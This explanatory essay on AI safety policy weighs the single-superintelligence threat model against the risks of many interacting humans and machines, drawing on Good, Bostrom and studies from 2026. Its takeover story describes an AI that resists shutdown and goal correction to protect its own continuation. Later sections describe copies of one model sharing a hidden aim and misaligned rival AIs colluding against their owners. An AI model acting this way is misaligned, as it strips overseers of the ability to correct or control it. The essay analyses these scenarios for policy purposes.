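# Should AI Safety Policy Focus on Human-Machine Social Systems or on a Single All-Powerful AI?

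## What are the two pictures of AI danger?

AI safety policy is the body of laws, standards and company rules that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Policymakers need some idea of where that harm will come from, and there are two competing pictures. The older one is the single-agent picture, in which the main danger is a single AI, acting as a unit, that gains decisive power over people. In the other, danger arises in human-machine social systems, which are networks of many people and many autonomous machines whose combined results nobody can infer from any one member.

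Some researchers, including Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), think policy has prepared for the wrong danger. Their misdirection argument is that preparing for a single all-powerful AI leads policy to the wrong priorities or the wrong tools. Judging this argument requires a fair account of the single-agent picture, which critics do not always give. Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, that critics often attack film plots instead.

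### From the intelligence explosion to the singleton

The single-agent picture goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. He wrote that this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

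Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) put the argument in the form that people still use. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. The paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, so it was not simply a warning.

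This argument allows for more than one such machine. The idea of a single dominant AI comes from adding an assumption about speed. If each round of improvement makes the next one faster, whoever is first may get so far ahead that nobody catches up.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage but rejected its reassurance. By "singularity" he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older models of the world stop working. John von Neumann had used the word earlier, but Vinge read him as meaning ordinary technical progress. Vinge objected that a machine of Good's kind would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confinement would fail because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would eventually come up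 with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour unrestricted models. Laws against building it would only ensure that someone else built it first. The last two objections concern rivalry among people and have little to do with the machine's psychology.

Vinge also listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, only one of which is a computer that becomes intelligent by itself. The others are biological enhancement of the brain, an interface so close that a person and a computer together count as superhuman, and a large computer network that might "wake up" together with its users. He thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might reach superhuman intelligence first. Networks of people and machines therefore appeared early in this literature, but as candidates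 for becoming one mind. Eden later found that careful accounts of the singularity share three features (superintelligence, acceleration and a sharp break with the past) but fall into two quite different scenarios, one about artificial minds and one about enhanced humans. He thought that mixing them up had caused endless confusion.

Policy documents now take most of their vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. In the AI debate, the word usually means an AI that fits this definition. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence might consist of, and an ensemble of networked computers would count. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual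 can, but they are not intellects, and one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

He later loosened this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which includes a collective form of superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry defines this form as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. One can improve such a system by adding intellects or organising them better, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter.

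A second term, singleton, is about power. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and a singleton may contain a huge variety of agents who pursue their own ends. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He saw the danger of depending entirely on one power, but also thought a singleton could stop arms races and prevent evolution from taking paths with terrible outcomes. Both problems arise in a world with many independent powers. Although critics associate Bostrom more than any other philosopher with the single all-powerful machine,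 he considered a single power one possible solution to these problems.

### Why one AI might take over

Superintelligence and singleton are separate ideas, since a brilliant machine with equally brilliant rivals is no singleton. They meet in Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, where two claims about motivation supply the danger. One is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi. The other is instrumental convergence: some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom named five:

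- staying in existence;
- keeping one's present final goals unchanged;
- becoming more intelligent;
- getting better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Even a modest goal offers little protection. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then go on gathering resources to keep rechecking the count.

Combined with Good's intelligence explosion, these claims yield a story in which one machine ends up where no one can correct it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the story roughly as follows.

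1. People find it hard to say exactly what they want a machine to do. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, it has reason to pursue the intermediate goals, including its own continued operation.
3. A machine that can improve its own intelligence does so repeatedly, and becomes superintelligent in a fairly short time.
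4. People notice that the machine is not doing what they meant. They try to shut it down or change its goal, and it resists, because either step would defeat the goal it has.
5. The machine plans and persuades far better than people do, so they cannot regain control.

The first step is a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system act as its developers, users or society intend. The last is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop the system.

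The number of agents matters more to some of these steps than to others. A badly specified goal is a problem whether there is one machine or a million. Rivals would make a difference at the final step, since other AI systems of similar power might resist the first one, bargain with it, or join it. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusions, such as expansion through the universe in search of resources, are about a "superintelligent singleton", an agent without significant rivals or opposition. He acknowledged that when an agent cannot be sure it has no equals, strategic considerations complicate the argument "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". This is a large qualification, and a reasonable starting point for anyone who wants to replace the single-agent picture.

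An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the idea and lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the sudden disasters it calls "bangs". In its example, someone asks the superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The paper also describes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have all but disappeared, which can happen without a takeover. Swoboda and colleagues restrict the term "existential risk" to extinction because the public discussion is mostly about extinction. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes a future in which people survive and have lost all say over their own affairs, which is the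 future that the many-agent picture makes easiest to imagine.

### Many people and many machines

The rival picture comes mostly from social science. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on settings such as financial markets, Wikipedia and social media, where software agents act alongside people. It defines such a system as a network of interdependent humans and autonomous machines whose interactions produce collective outcomes that cannot be deduced from human or machine behaviour alone. A machine belongs in the system if it and the other actors influence each other, whether it follows a few if-then rules or learns from data as it goes. The paper stresses that even simple, unintelligent agents can produce results nobody intended when they are numerous and depend on one another.

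The behavior of a system of people and machines can't be worked out by studying its parts separately. Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three layers of effect. First, when trading programs enter a market, they trade differently from people, so prices would move differently even if no human trader noticed them. Second, people who do notice the programs treat them differently from human rivals, and the programs also respond to one another. Third, the mere suspicion that programs are present can change how human traders deal with each other. Someone who studied every program and every trader in isolation would miss the second and third layers.

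The idea of human-machine social systems has forerunners going back decades. Sociotechnical systems research treats an organisation's people and equipment as parts of one system, so that a change in either has to fit the other. Actor-network theory, a school of sociology, counts objects as well as people among the things that shape events. The review also names work on cyber-physical social systems, social machines and human-machine networks. It shares with all of these the assumption that humans and machines form a single social system, but it studies many separate machines that differ from each other instead of treating "technology" as one thing. Its scope is fairly narrow. It excludes recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next, as background infrastructure. It also excludes coordinated networks of bots, though a policymaker would probably want to include both.

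Bostrom's collective superintelligence has to perform superbly as a whole to count as one. A human-machine social system looks similar at first, but it can have clever members and still perform very badly.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Safety researchers have often sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses a system to cause harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite a case that shows how easily AI can be misused, in which researchers had a system built to design medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

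In their 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, to accident and misuse. They argued that people who ask only about accident and misuse tend to look at the last step in the chain of causes, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. Structural risk arises earlier in the chain, when AI shifts the incentives of people and organisations or the balance of power between them. This can make harm more likely even if every system works and nobody means any harm. For example, if better image analysis let two nuclear powers track each other's missile submarines, each would have to fear losing its means of retaliation to a first strike. Each would then have more reason to shoot early in a crisis, even though the software worked correctly.

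Structural risk is closely related to the idea of a human-machine social system, but it refers to a kind of cause rather than a kind of system. Accidents and misuse also happen inside these systems, for example when someone releases a program written to mislead the other traders in a market.

### Two distinctions that often get merged

People arguing about AI risk often conflate two questions: whether the harms are already here or still to come, and whether they come from one system or from many people and machines acting on one another. The questions are independent, and every combination of answers has a plausible example.

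| | One AI system | Many people and machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-term** | A faulty hiring system marks down qualified applicants | Trading programs react to one another and a market crashes |
| **Long-term** | One superintelligent AI takes control away from people | People slowly lose influence as many institutions hand decisions to AI |

The remedies differ more between the columns than between the rows. An employer can test the hiring system, find the fault and repair it, but when a market crashes there may be no faulty program to repair, because each one can still pass its owner's tests. Tsvetkova and colleagues list price spikes and crashes as collective outcomes of high-frequency trading, and they point out that designers typically build market algorithms to benefit the owner, without regard for the stability of the market. The lower right-hand cell, which some researchers call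 gradual disempowerment, is the same kind of problem over a longer period and on a wider scale.

The line between the columns is not sharp. If most large employers buy the same hiring system, a fault in it shuts the same applicants out everywhere, and the case moves towards the right-hand column. A takeover by ten thousand copies of one AI, all following one plan, belongs in the left-hand column because the copies act as a unit. The distinctions in the rows are even less sharp. "Long-term" is an odd label for superhuman intelligence, which early forecasters expected about now. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and at the end of 2026 four years of that window remain.

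The misdirection argument is mainly about where AI danger comes from. According to this argument, policy treats the danger as the work of one powerful system and neglects what happens between systems. That complaint would apply to next year's markets as much as to the next century's governments. The public debate has mostly been about timing. Swoboda and colleagues use the name "Distraction Argument" for the objection that talk of hypothetical future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms that AI causes today. One of their examples is Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wanted the focus on misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy instead of on speculative dangers. Someone could make this objection whether they thought the present harms came from single systems or from networks of them.

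So the division between "present harms" and "existential risk" camps is a poor guide to who should accept the misdirection argument. Someone who mainly fears that humans will slowly lose influence over the coming decades belongs to the existential risk camp but can accept the argument in full.

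## Is a single all-powerful AI the wrong thing to prepare for?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the misdirection argument most directly in a short *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the old picture of the singularity, in which one enormous mind improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else, "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

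All three belong to a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence. Google builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and would benefit if governments stopped trying to prevent superintelligence. Some readers will want to discount the essay a little for that. A small discount seems right, because Evans and colleagues also ask governments to run AI systems that check on the AI of private companies, which a company lobbyist would be unlikely to request, and their argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

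### The argument in steps

Evans and colleagues write in a sweeping style and do not number their premises. Put in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligence is social. It comes from different perspectives acting on one another, and it is not a single quantity that a machine could simply have more of.
2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation and not from better individual brains.
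3. The next leap will come the same way, from huge numbers of people and AI agents who cooperate and compete.
4. So a single mind that outgrows everyone else is very unlikely to appear.
5. Policy that assumes a "monolithic singularity" therefore aims to prevent a technology that may never exist.
6. Policymakers should attend instead to mixed systems of people and AI, and to the institutions that hold those systems together.

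Evans and colleagues support their claim about earlier leaps in intelligence with a short history. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved knowledge into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who ran the grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the system was more intelligent than he was.

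They support the claim about the next leap by pointing out that language models learn from a vast record of people communicating, so their training data is already social. They add that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can now split into copies, divide up a job and merge the results. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions.

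Evans and colleagues begin with the strong claim that the idea of a single mind is almost certainly a mistake, but end with the weaker claim that such a mind may never exist. Most things people insure against may never happen either, so the weaker claim alone doesn't justify a change of policy. They would also need to show either that a single dominant AI is too unlikely to be worth preparing for, or that preparing for one is itself harmful. The essay doesn't argue separately for either, so its case depends heavily on whether the earlier steps support the strong claim.

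### A conversation inside one model

To argue that intelligence is social in machines as well as in people, Evans and colleagues rely on an experiment that two of them helped to run. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. They examined whether that working reads like a monologue or a conversation.

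Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the reasoning for each problem and counted four behaviours: asking a question and then answering it, switching perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its closest ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to switch perspective, and 19 points more likely to reconcile views. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were even larger. The gaps remained when they controlled for the length of the reasoning, and the size of the ordinary models made no difference.

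Kim and colleagues tested whether a language model can count the speakers in a text, using 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. The model's estimates correlated at 0.86 with the true number of speakers, but with four speakers it assigned only 69% of the words to the right person.

All of this evidence is correlational. To test for causation, Kim and colleagues used a much smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature becomes active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise in conversation. The researchers added this feature to the model's activity while it worked on 1,024 puzzles from the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational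 behaviours became more frequent. When they subtracted the feature, accuracy fell to 23.8%. Other randomly chosen conversational features also helped, but only by about 4 points more than random features of other kinds.

They also trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on the same game and rewarded it only for right answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and conflict between perspectives became more common even though neither was rewarded. A model first trained on dialogues learned faster than one first trained on monologues about the same problems, scoring 38% against 28% after 40 steps. With a second small model, the scores were 40% and 18% at step 150.

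Amplifying the surprise feature doubled accuracy, which is a big effect, but the result of subtracting it is at least as interesting. The model's reasoning became flat, with much less questioning and conflict, yet accuracy fell by only about 3 points. If the model relied on conversation to reason, removing so much of it should have hurt accuracy more. Amplifying the feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle, so some of what looks like debate may be ordinary double-checking. In the statistical breakdown by Kim and colleagues, checking and similar habits account for a bit over a fifth of the effect. The rest could come from conversation or from something nobody measured.

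Evans and colleagues make a stronger claim, that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of frontier reasoning models. But the causal tests used small models and mostly one arithmetic game. The evidence for the big models is a statistical analysis of which behaviours go along with right answers.

Even if the finding holds for every model, it doesn't follow that a reasoning model is a group. A chess player who thinks "she takes the bishop, then I fork her rooks" has two players in mind but is still one player. Likewise, the debate in a model's chain of thought comes from one set of parameters and ends in one answer, and the operator can switch it all off at once. Kim and colleagues avoid taking sides on whether the chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues write that robust reasoning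 is social "even when it occurs within a single mind", which seems to concede the point that matters for policy. If one mind can contain the society, then one mind could be the superintelligence, and Good's ultraintelligent machine may simply reason by arguing with itself.

The finding might favour the single system. If debate improves reasoning and a model can stage the debate internally, there is less to gain from assembling many models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with multi-agent systems on questions that require linking several facts, and the single agent did better when both had the same amount of text to think in. The result covers only one kind of task, but it at least shows that reasoning can be social without involving several agents.

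### Do earlier leaps bind the next one?

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, takes the idea of social intelligence further than Evans and colleagues. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has been around for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can do things that no person can do alone. He sees artificial superintelligence as one more way to map and extend human relationships.

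Whether Weyl is right depends on how "superintelligence" is defined. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies, and if they count, superintelligence is everywhere. That broader usage is legitimate, but it doesn't help a government judge whether somebody will build an AI that far outthinks people. Weyl's practical point is more useful. He argues that separating digital systems from people makes those systems dangerous, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable, and not very useful, because they have no place in how people produce things. His model of the alternative is Kaizen, the Japanese factory practice in which line workers received well-chosen information about the whole production process and used it to improve their own step. This is good advice for engineers, but it assumes that they could build the separated systems the other side fears.

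The historical premise has a different weakness. It rests on a handful of cases, and in all of them the individual brain was more or less fixed. Nobody could copy a clever person, run them faster or give them more memory, and what one person learned reached others slowly, through talk and imitation. Organisation was the one thing people could improve quickly. An AI developer can also buy more hardware, speed the model up, or start ten thousand copies that all know what the original knew. So the historical pattern may be due to a limitation that AI does not share. Evans and colleagues recognise that agents can copy themselves, but they treat copying as a further source of plurality and not as a reason to doubt the analogy.

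The biological analogy may not help Evans and colleagues much either. They model the next leap on the major evolutionary transitions, in which things that used to live independently become parts of something larger that acts as a unit, as when single cells came together to form one animal. They describe every earlier intelligence explosion as the emergence of a new "socially aggregated unit of cognition", and they compare future societies of agents to corporations and states, which act in ways no member can fully control. Someone worried about loss of control could accept all of this, and would find little comfort in the example of the Sumerian scribe if people are about to take over his job.

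A leap in intelligence that comes from many minds can still look like a single overwhelming power to everyone outside it. Many ordinary people who could talk to each other were enough to give humans control over chimpanzees' future, without any one giant human mind.

### Copies and coalitions

How different trillions of agents would be from one another depends on how many models they run on. If a billion agents are copies of four models, they count as only about four agents for some purposes.

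One such purpose is catching mistakes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers work in which several instances of a language model propose answers, criticise each other over a few rounds and settle on a joint answer. This reduced errors in mathematical word problems and factual questions. But in one system, the developers found it critical to use different underlying models.

In one experiment from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of a small reasoning model debated for three rounds. On a hard test of general knowledge, debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90% but used almost fifteen times as much text as a single copy needed. On a different test, the share of problems on which at least one copy had the right answer fell from 75% to 73% after debate, whereas it stayed at 75% when each copy reviewed its own work alone. So on some problems, debate led every copy that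 had the right answer to abandon it. The difference is small, and so was the trial, but it fits the broader finding that copies of one model do better correcting themselves in isolation than in an unguided debate.

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems check other AI systems. For instance, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software. These checks need systems that make different mistakes. If the auditor runs on the same model as the hiring software, it will probably miss whatever the software missed.

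Copies of one model can share errors without sharing goals. Two copies can take opposite sides in a negotiation when their operators tell them to, and there is no reason for agents working for rival firms to compete less hard just because they came from the same training run. But if training leaves a model with an unwanted aim that appears only in rare conditions, every copy has that aim, and the copies could act as one without communicating. The debate experiments don't show which outcome is more likely, because they measured answers to test questions.

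Rival AIs could end up on the same side without being copies of each other. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites the worst ending of the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China each deploy an AI to defend against the other's. Both AIs are misaligned, and instead of fighting they make a deal at their owners' expense. The group concedes that defence might work if only some of the AIs were misaligned. So whether defence works depends on how many of the AIs are aligned, not just on how many there are.

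An older argument is that a single AI could also come to dominate a crowded field if one competitor gets ahead and its advantage compounds. The field would stay crowded if leaked ideas or shared obstacles kept that advantage from compounding. The outcome depends on how fast the leader pulls away, a question the social theory of intelligence does not answer.

### The case for planning anyway

AI Futures Project wrote its essay against "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts that AI will spread slowly and stay mostly under human control. The essay's replies also apply fairly well to Evans and colleagues.

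AI Futures Project responds to the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. It agrees that close comparisons are hopeless, such as whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but argues that Mozart was still smarter than a tree shrew. If only tree shrews had ever existed and Mozart was due in a few years, the shrews would be right to discuss his arrival in terms of greater intelligence. The group also cites a spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the same style of argument and purports to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size can be hard to compare when the objects are a person and a long thin snake or a hot air balloon, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

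The positive case starts with AI companies, where AI Futures Project expects AI to be improving AI in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt a new tool, but an AI company faces little regulation, knows the technology better than anybody, and already uses its latest models in its own work. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not slow the loop. Other parts of society may also adopt AI faster than hospitals and courts do. The group cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

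There is also little reason to think progress would stop at the human level, because human performance isn't really a fixed level. In forecasting, for example, the best known performers in 1980 were professional pundits. Researchers then found a small group of amateurs who did much better, and software that combines many people's forecasts later improved on the amateurs. At any of these stages, an observer could have mistaken the best performance so far for the limit of what is possible.

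AI Futures Project also thinks that outside controls, such as monitoring and audits, suit the early period when AI is about as capable as people. It cites the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that every security threat is either Mossad or not-Mossad, and that a good password is enough unless the threat is Mossad, in which case nothing is. Intelligence agencies, which do face opponents that capable, work hard to make sure their own staff are loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which researchers have to work on before the system that needs it arrives.

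One objection is that all this is speculative. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the argument over the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the growth curve, while the other had seen many scares come to nothing and expected this one to do the same. AI Futures Project does not claim that the first camp is always right, only that someone who is very uncertain about a danger should not behave like someone who is sure of being safe. This point exposes a gap in the argument of Evans and colleagues, which treats "may never exist" as if it meant "will not exist".

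In its reply, AI Futures Project argues that even if superintelligence is impossible, people will face machines as capable as the brightest humans, many times faster, and "mass-produceable at will". This fallback argument doesn't require a single all-powerful AI. A workforce of such machines would be a human-machine social system by any definition, and most of the reasons for wanting to know in advance whether they can be trusted would still apply.

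Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi (2025), a critic, writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that they use the same chain of reasoning as Good and Bostrom (self-improvement, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment) but present the outcome as certain, and that they favour a moratorium. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether there is one superhuman AI or a thousand, since any one of them would be enough to cause the disaster. But a government that put the chance of disaster at 5% would already have plenty of reason to plan, and a claim of inevitability is easier to attack than a claim of risk.

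El Louadi disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion using the record of 2023 to 2025. He finds no system that kept improving itself without people, and no important new architecture that a model invented. The curves relating computing power to performance were smooth, without the sudden bend an explosion would produce. He thinks sixty years without any sign of Good's feedback loop should make people more sceptical, and in principle he is right, because a theory's repeated failure to predict correctly counts against it.

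His two charts are weaker evidence than he takes them to be. He drew the line he labels as observed progress by using a published formula to convert growth in computing power into expected performance, not by measuring losses. The formula is smooth, so the line would have been smooth whatever had happened. The other chart shows research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while annual gains on an exam called MMLU shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU is scored out of 100, so a student who goes from 70 to 86 one year cannot gain another 16 points the next.

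### What happened in 2026

El Louadi dated his paper 30 November 2025. Within a year there was a bend in a curve.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast.

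This drop would mark the start of an intelligence explosion only if AI caused it. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-running research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although it credits AI with meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and gained the benefits of two years of ordinary human research at once. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports but doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn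 to solve scientific problems and write code.

A METR investigation at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked more directly at what is causing faster AI progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considers this share very uncertain, that the index used to measure progress favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted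 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), understands METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

So part of Good's loop now exists, with people still in it. Evans and colleagues could fairly say they predicted this, since a researcher with a team of AI assistants is their idea of a "centaur", a composite of human and machine. But it is happening inside a few companies, and it makes the best-placed of them faster. The evidence therefore makes it more plausible than it was a year ago that a leader's advantage compounds, which is the assumption behind predicting that a crowded field will become a singleton, but it has little bearing on whether intelligence is social.

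People disagree about how far the loop has progressed. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's figure puts Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The real tasks that AI completes there are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and the gap widened between June and October. Both may be right, because benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with checkable answers, unlike most work.

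Inventing a better way to train models is a particularly untidy task, and Good's argument depends on it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two strong models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. El Louadi's point about human inventors still held at that point, even if his claim about smooth curves no longer did.

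Mathematics looks very different. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is strong evidence against the view that machine reasoning levels off around the ability of the best people, at least where a computer can check the result. The evidence on the social premise is mixed. A person and a machine worked on the proof together, which fits the view of Evans and colleagues, but Alpöge says Claude was well ahead of him towards the end.

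OpenAI's experience with mathematics is also some evidence against the claim that intelligence is not one quantity. Its models had been given open problems for more than a year. When OpenAI moved to a model with a log-perplexity (the same measure of loss) of about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another. OpenAI describes loss as a guide to nearly everything its models have become able to do, from writing a coherent paragraph onwards. Loss doesn't capture everything, since training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering the loss. But one would not expect a single scale to track this much if "smarter" were an empty word. OpenAI also admits that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, which is a problem for any policy of waiting for clear signs.

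Several companies remained in close competition over the year, as Evans and colleagues would expect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all produced major mathematical results within a short time of one another, and none has publicly pulled far ahead of the others. The public evidence is incomplete, however, because METR found that the models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased.

In October 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. If so, the safety margin shrinks as the models improve, both for a single agent and for a population of them.

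## How could a focus on superintelligence distort policy?

Preparing for a single all-powerful AI might do no harm even if one is unlikely to emerge, so critics who say this focus misdirects policy need to explain how the preparation itself does damage. They have offered four explanations. Preparing for superintelligence may use up attention that governments need elsewhere, give AI companies too much influence over the agenda, lead to rules that focus on the wrong thing, or lead to safety measures that are themselves harmful. Critics often combine these complaints, but each needs its own evidence, and rebutting one may not rebut the others.

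### Limited attention

The complaint that superintelligence draws attention away from present risks became common in May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should notice when science fiction is "dressed up as science" and turn to the risks that are already here. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement signed by some of the field's top experts. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

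In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected to the words "global priority". (Agüera y Arcas is the Google executive who later wrote the *Science* essay with Evans and Bratton.) They don't want research on extinction to stop, but they argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Public attention also tends to gather on a few subjects, they say, because people take cues from one another about what matters. They compare AI with a large asteroid impact, which could wipe out humanity. Societies spend little on preventing one because it is improbable and the money would have to come from more pressing problems such as climate change.

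Richards and colleagues also claim that giving priority to existential risk can get in the way of work on known harms, but that giving priority to known harms doesn't get in the way of work on existential risk. They reason that a rogue AI would have to exploit weaknesses that people can already work on. To get power plants built or weapons launched, it would probably have to manipulate someone, and the training and software that protect people from today's scams would help against that too. It would also have to replace the humans who mine its metals, make its chips and lay its cables. Automating all of that would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

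The asymmetry looks doubtful, because each kind of work can help with the other. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that some research on existential risk would bring benefits soon, such as work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics or detecting manipulative behaviour. On the other side of the debate, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for *TIME*, that dealing with present problems could help to prevent extinction. The two kinds of work still compete for ministers' time, but less than they would if the asymmetry held.

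The checkpoints may also be less reassuring than they sound. Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of them come after a superintelligence exists, when it could manipulate the people who control its chips and its off switch. The remaining checkpoints come before anyone builds one, and somebody has to be watching for them, which is an argument for paying attention early.

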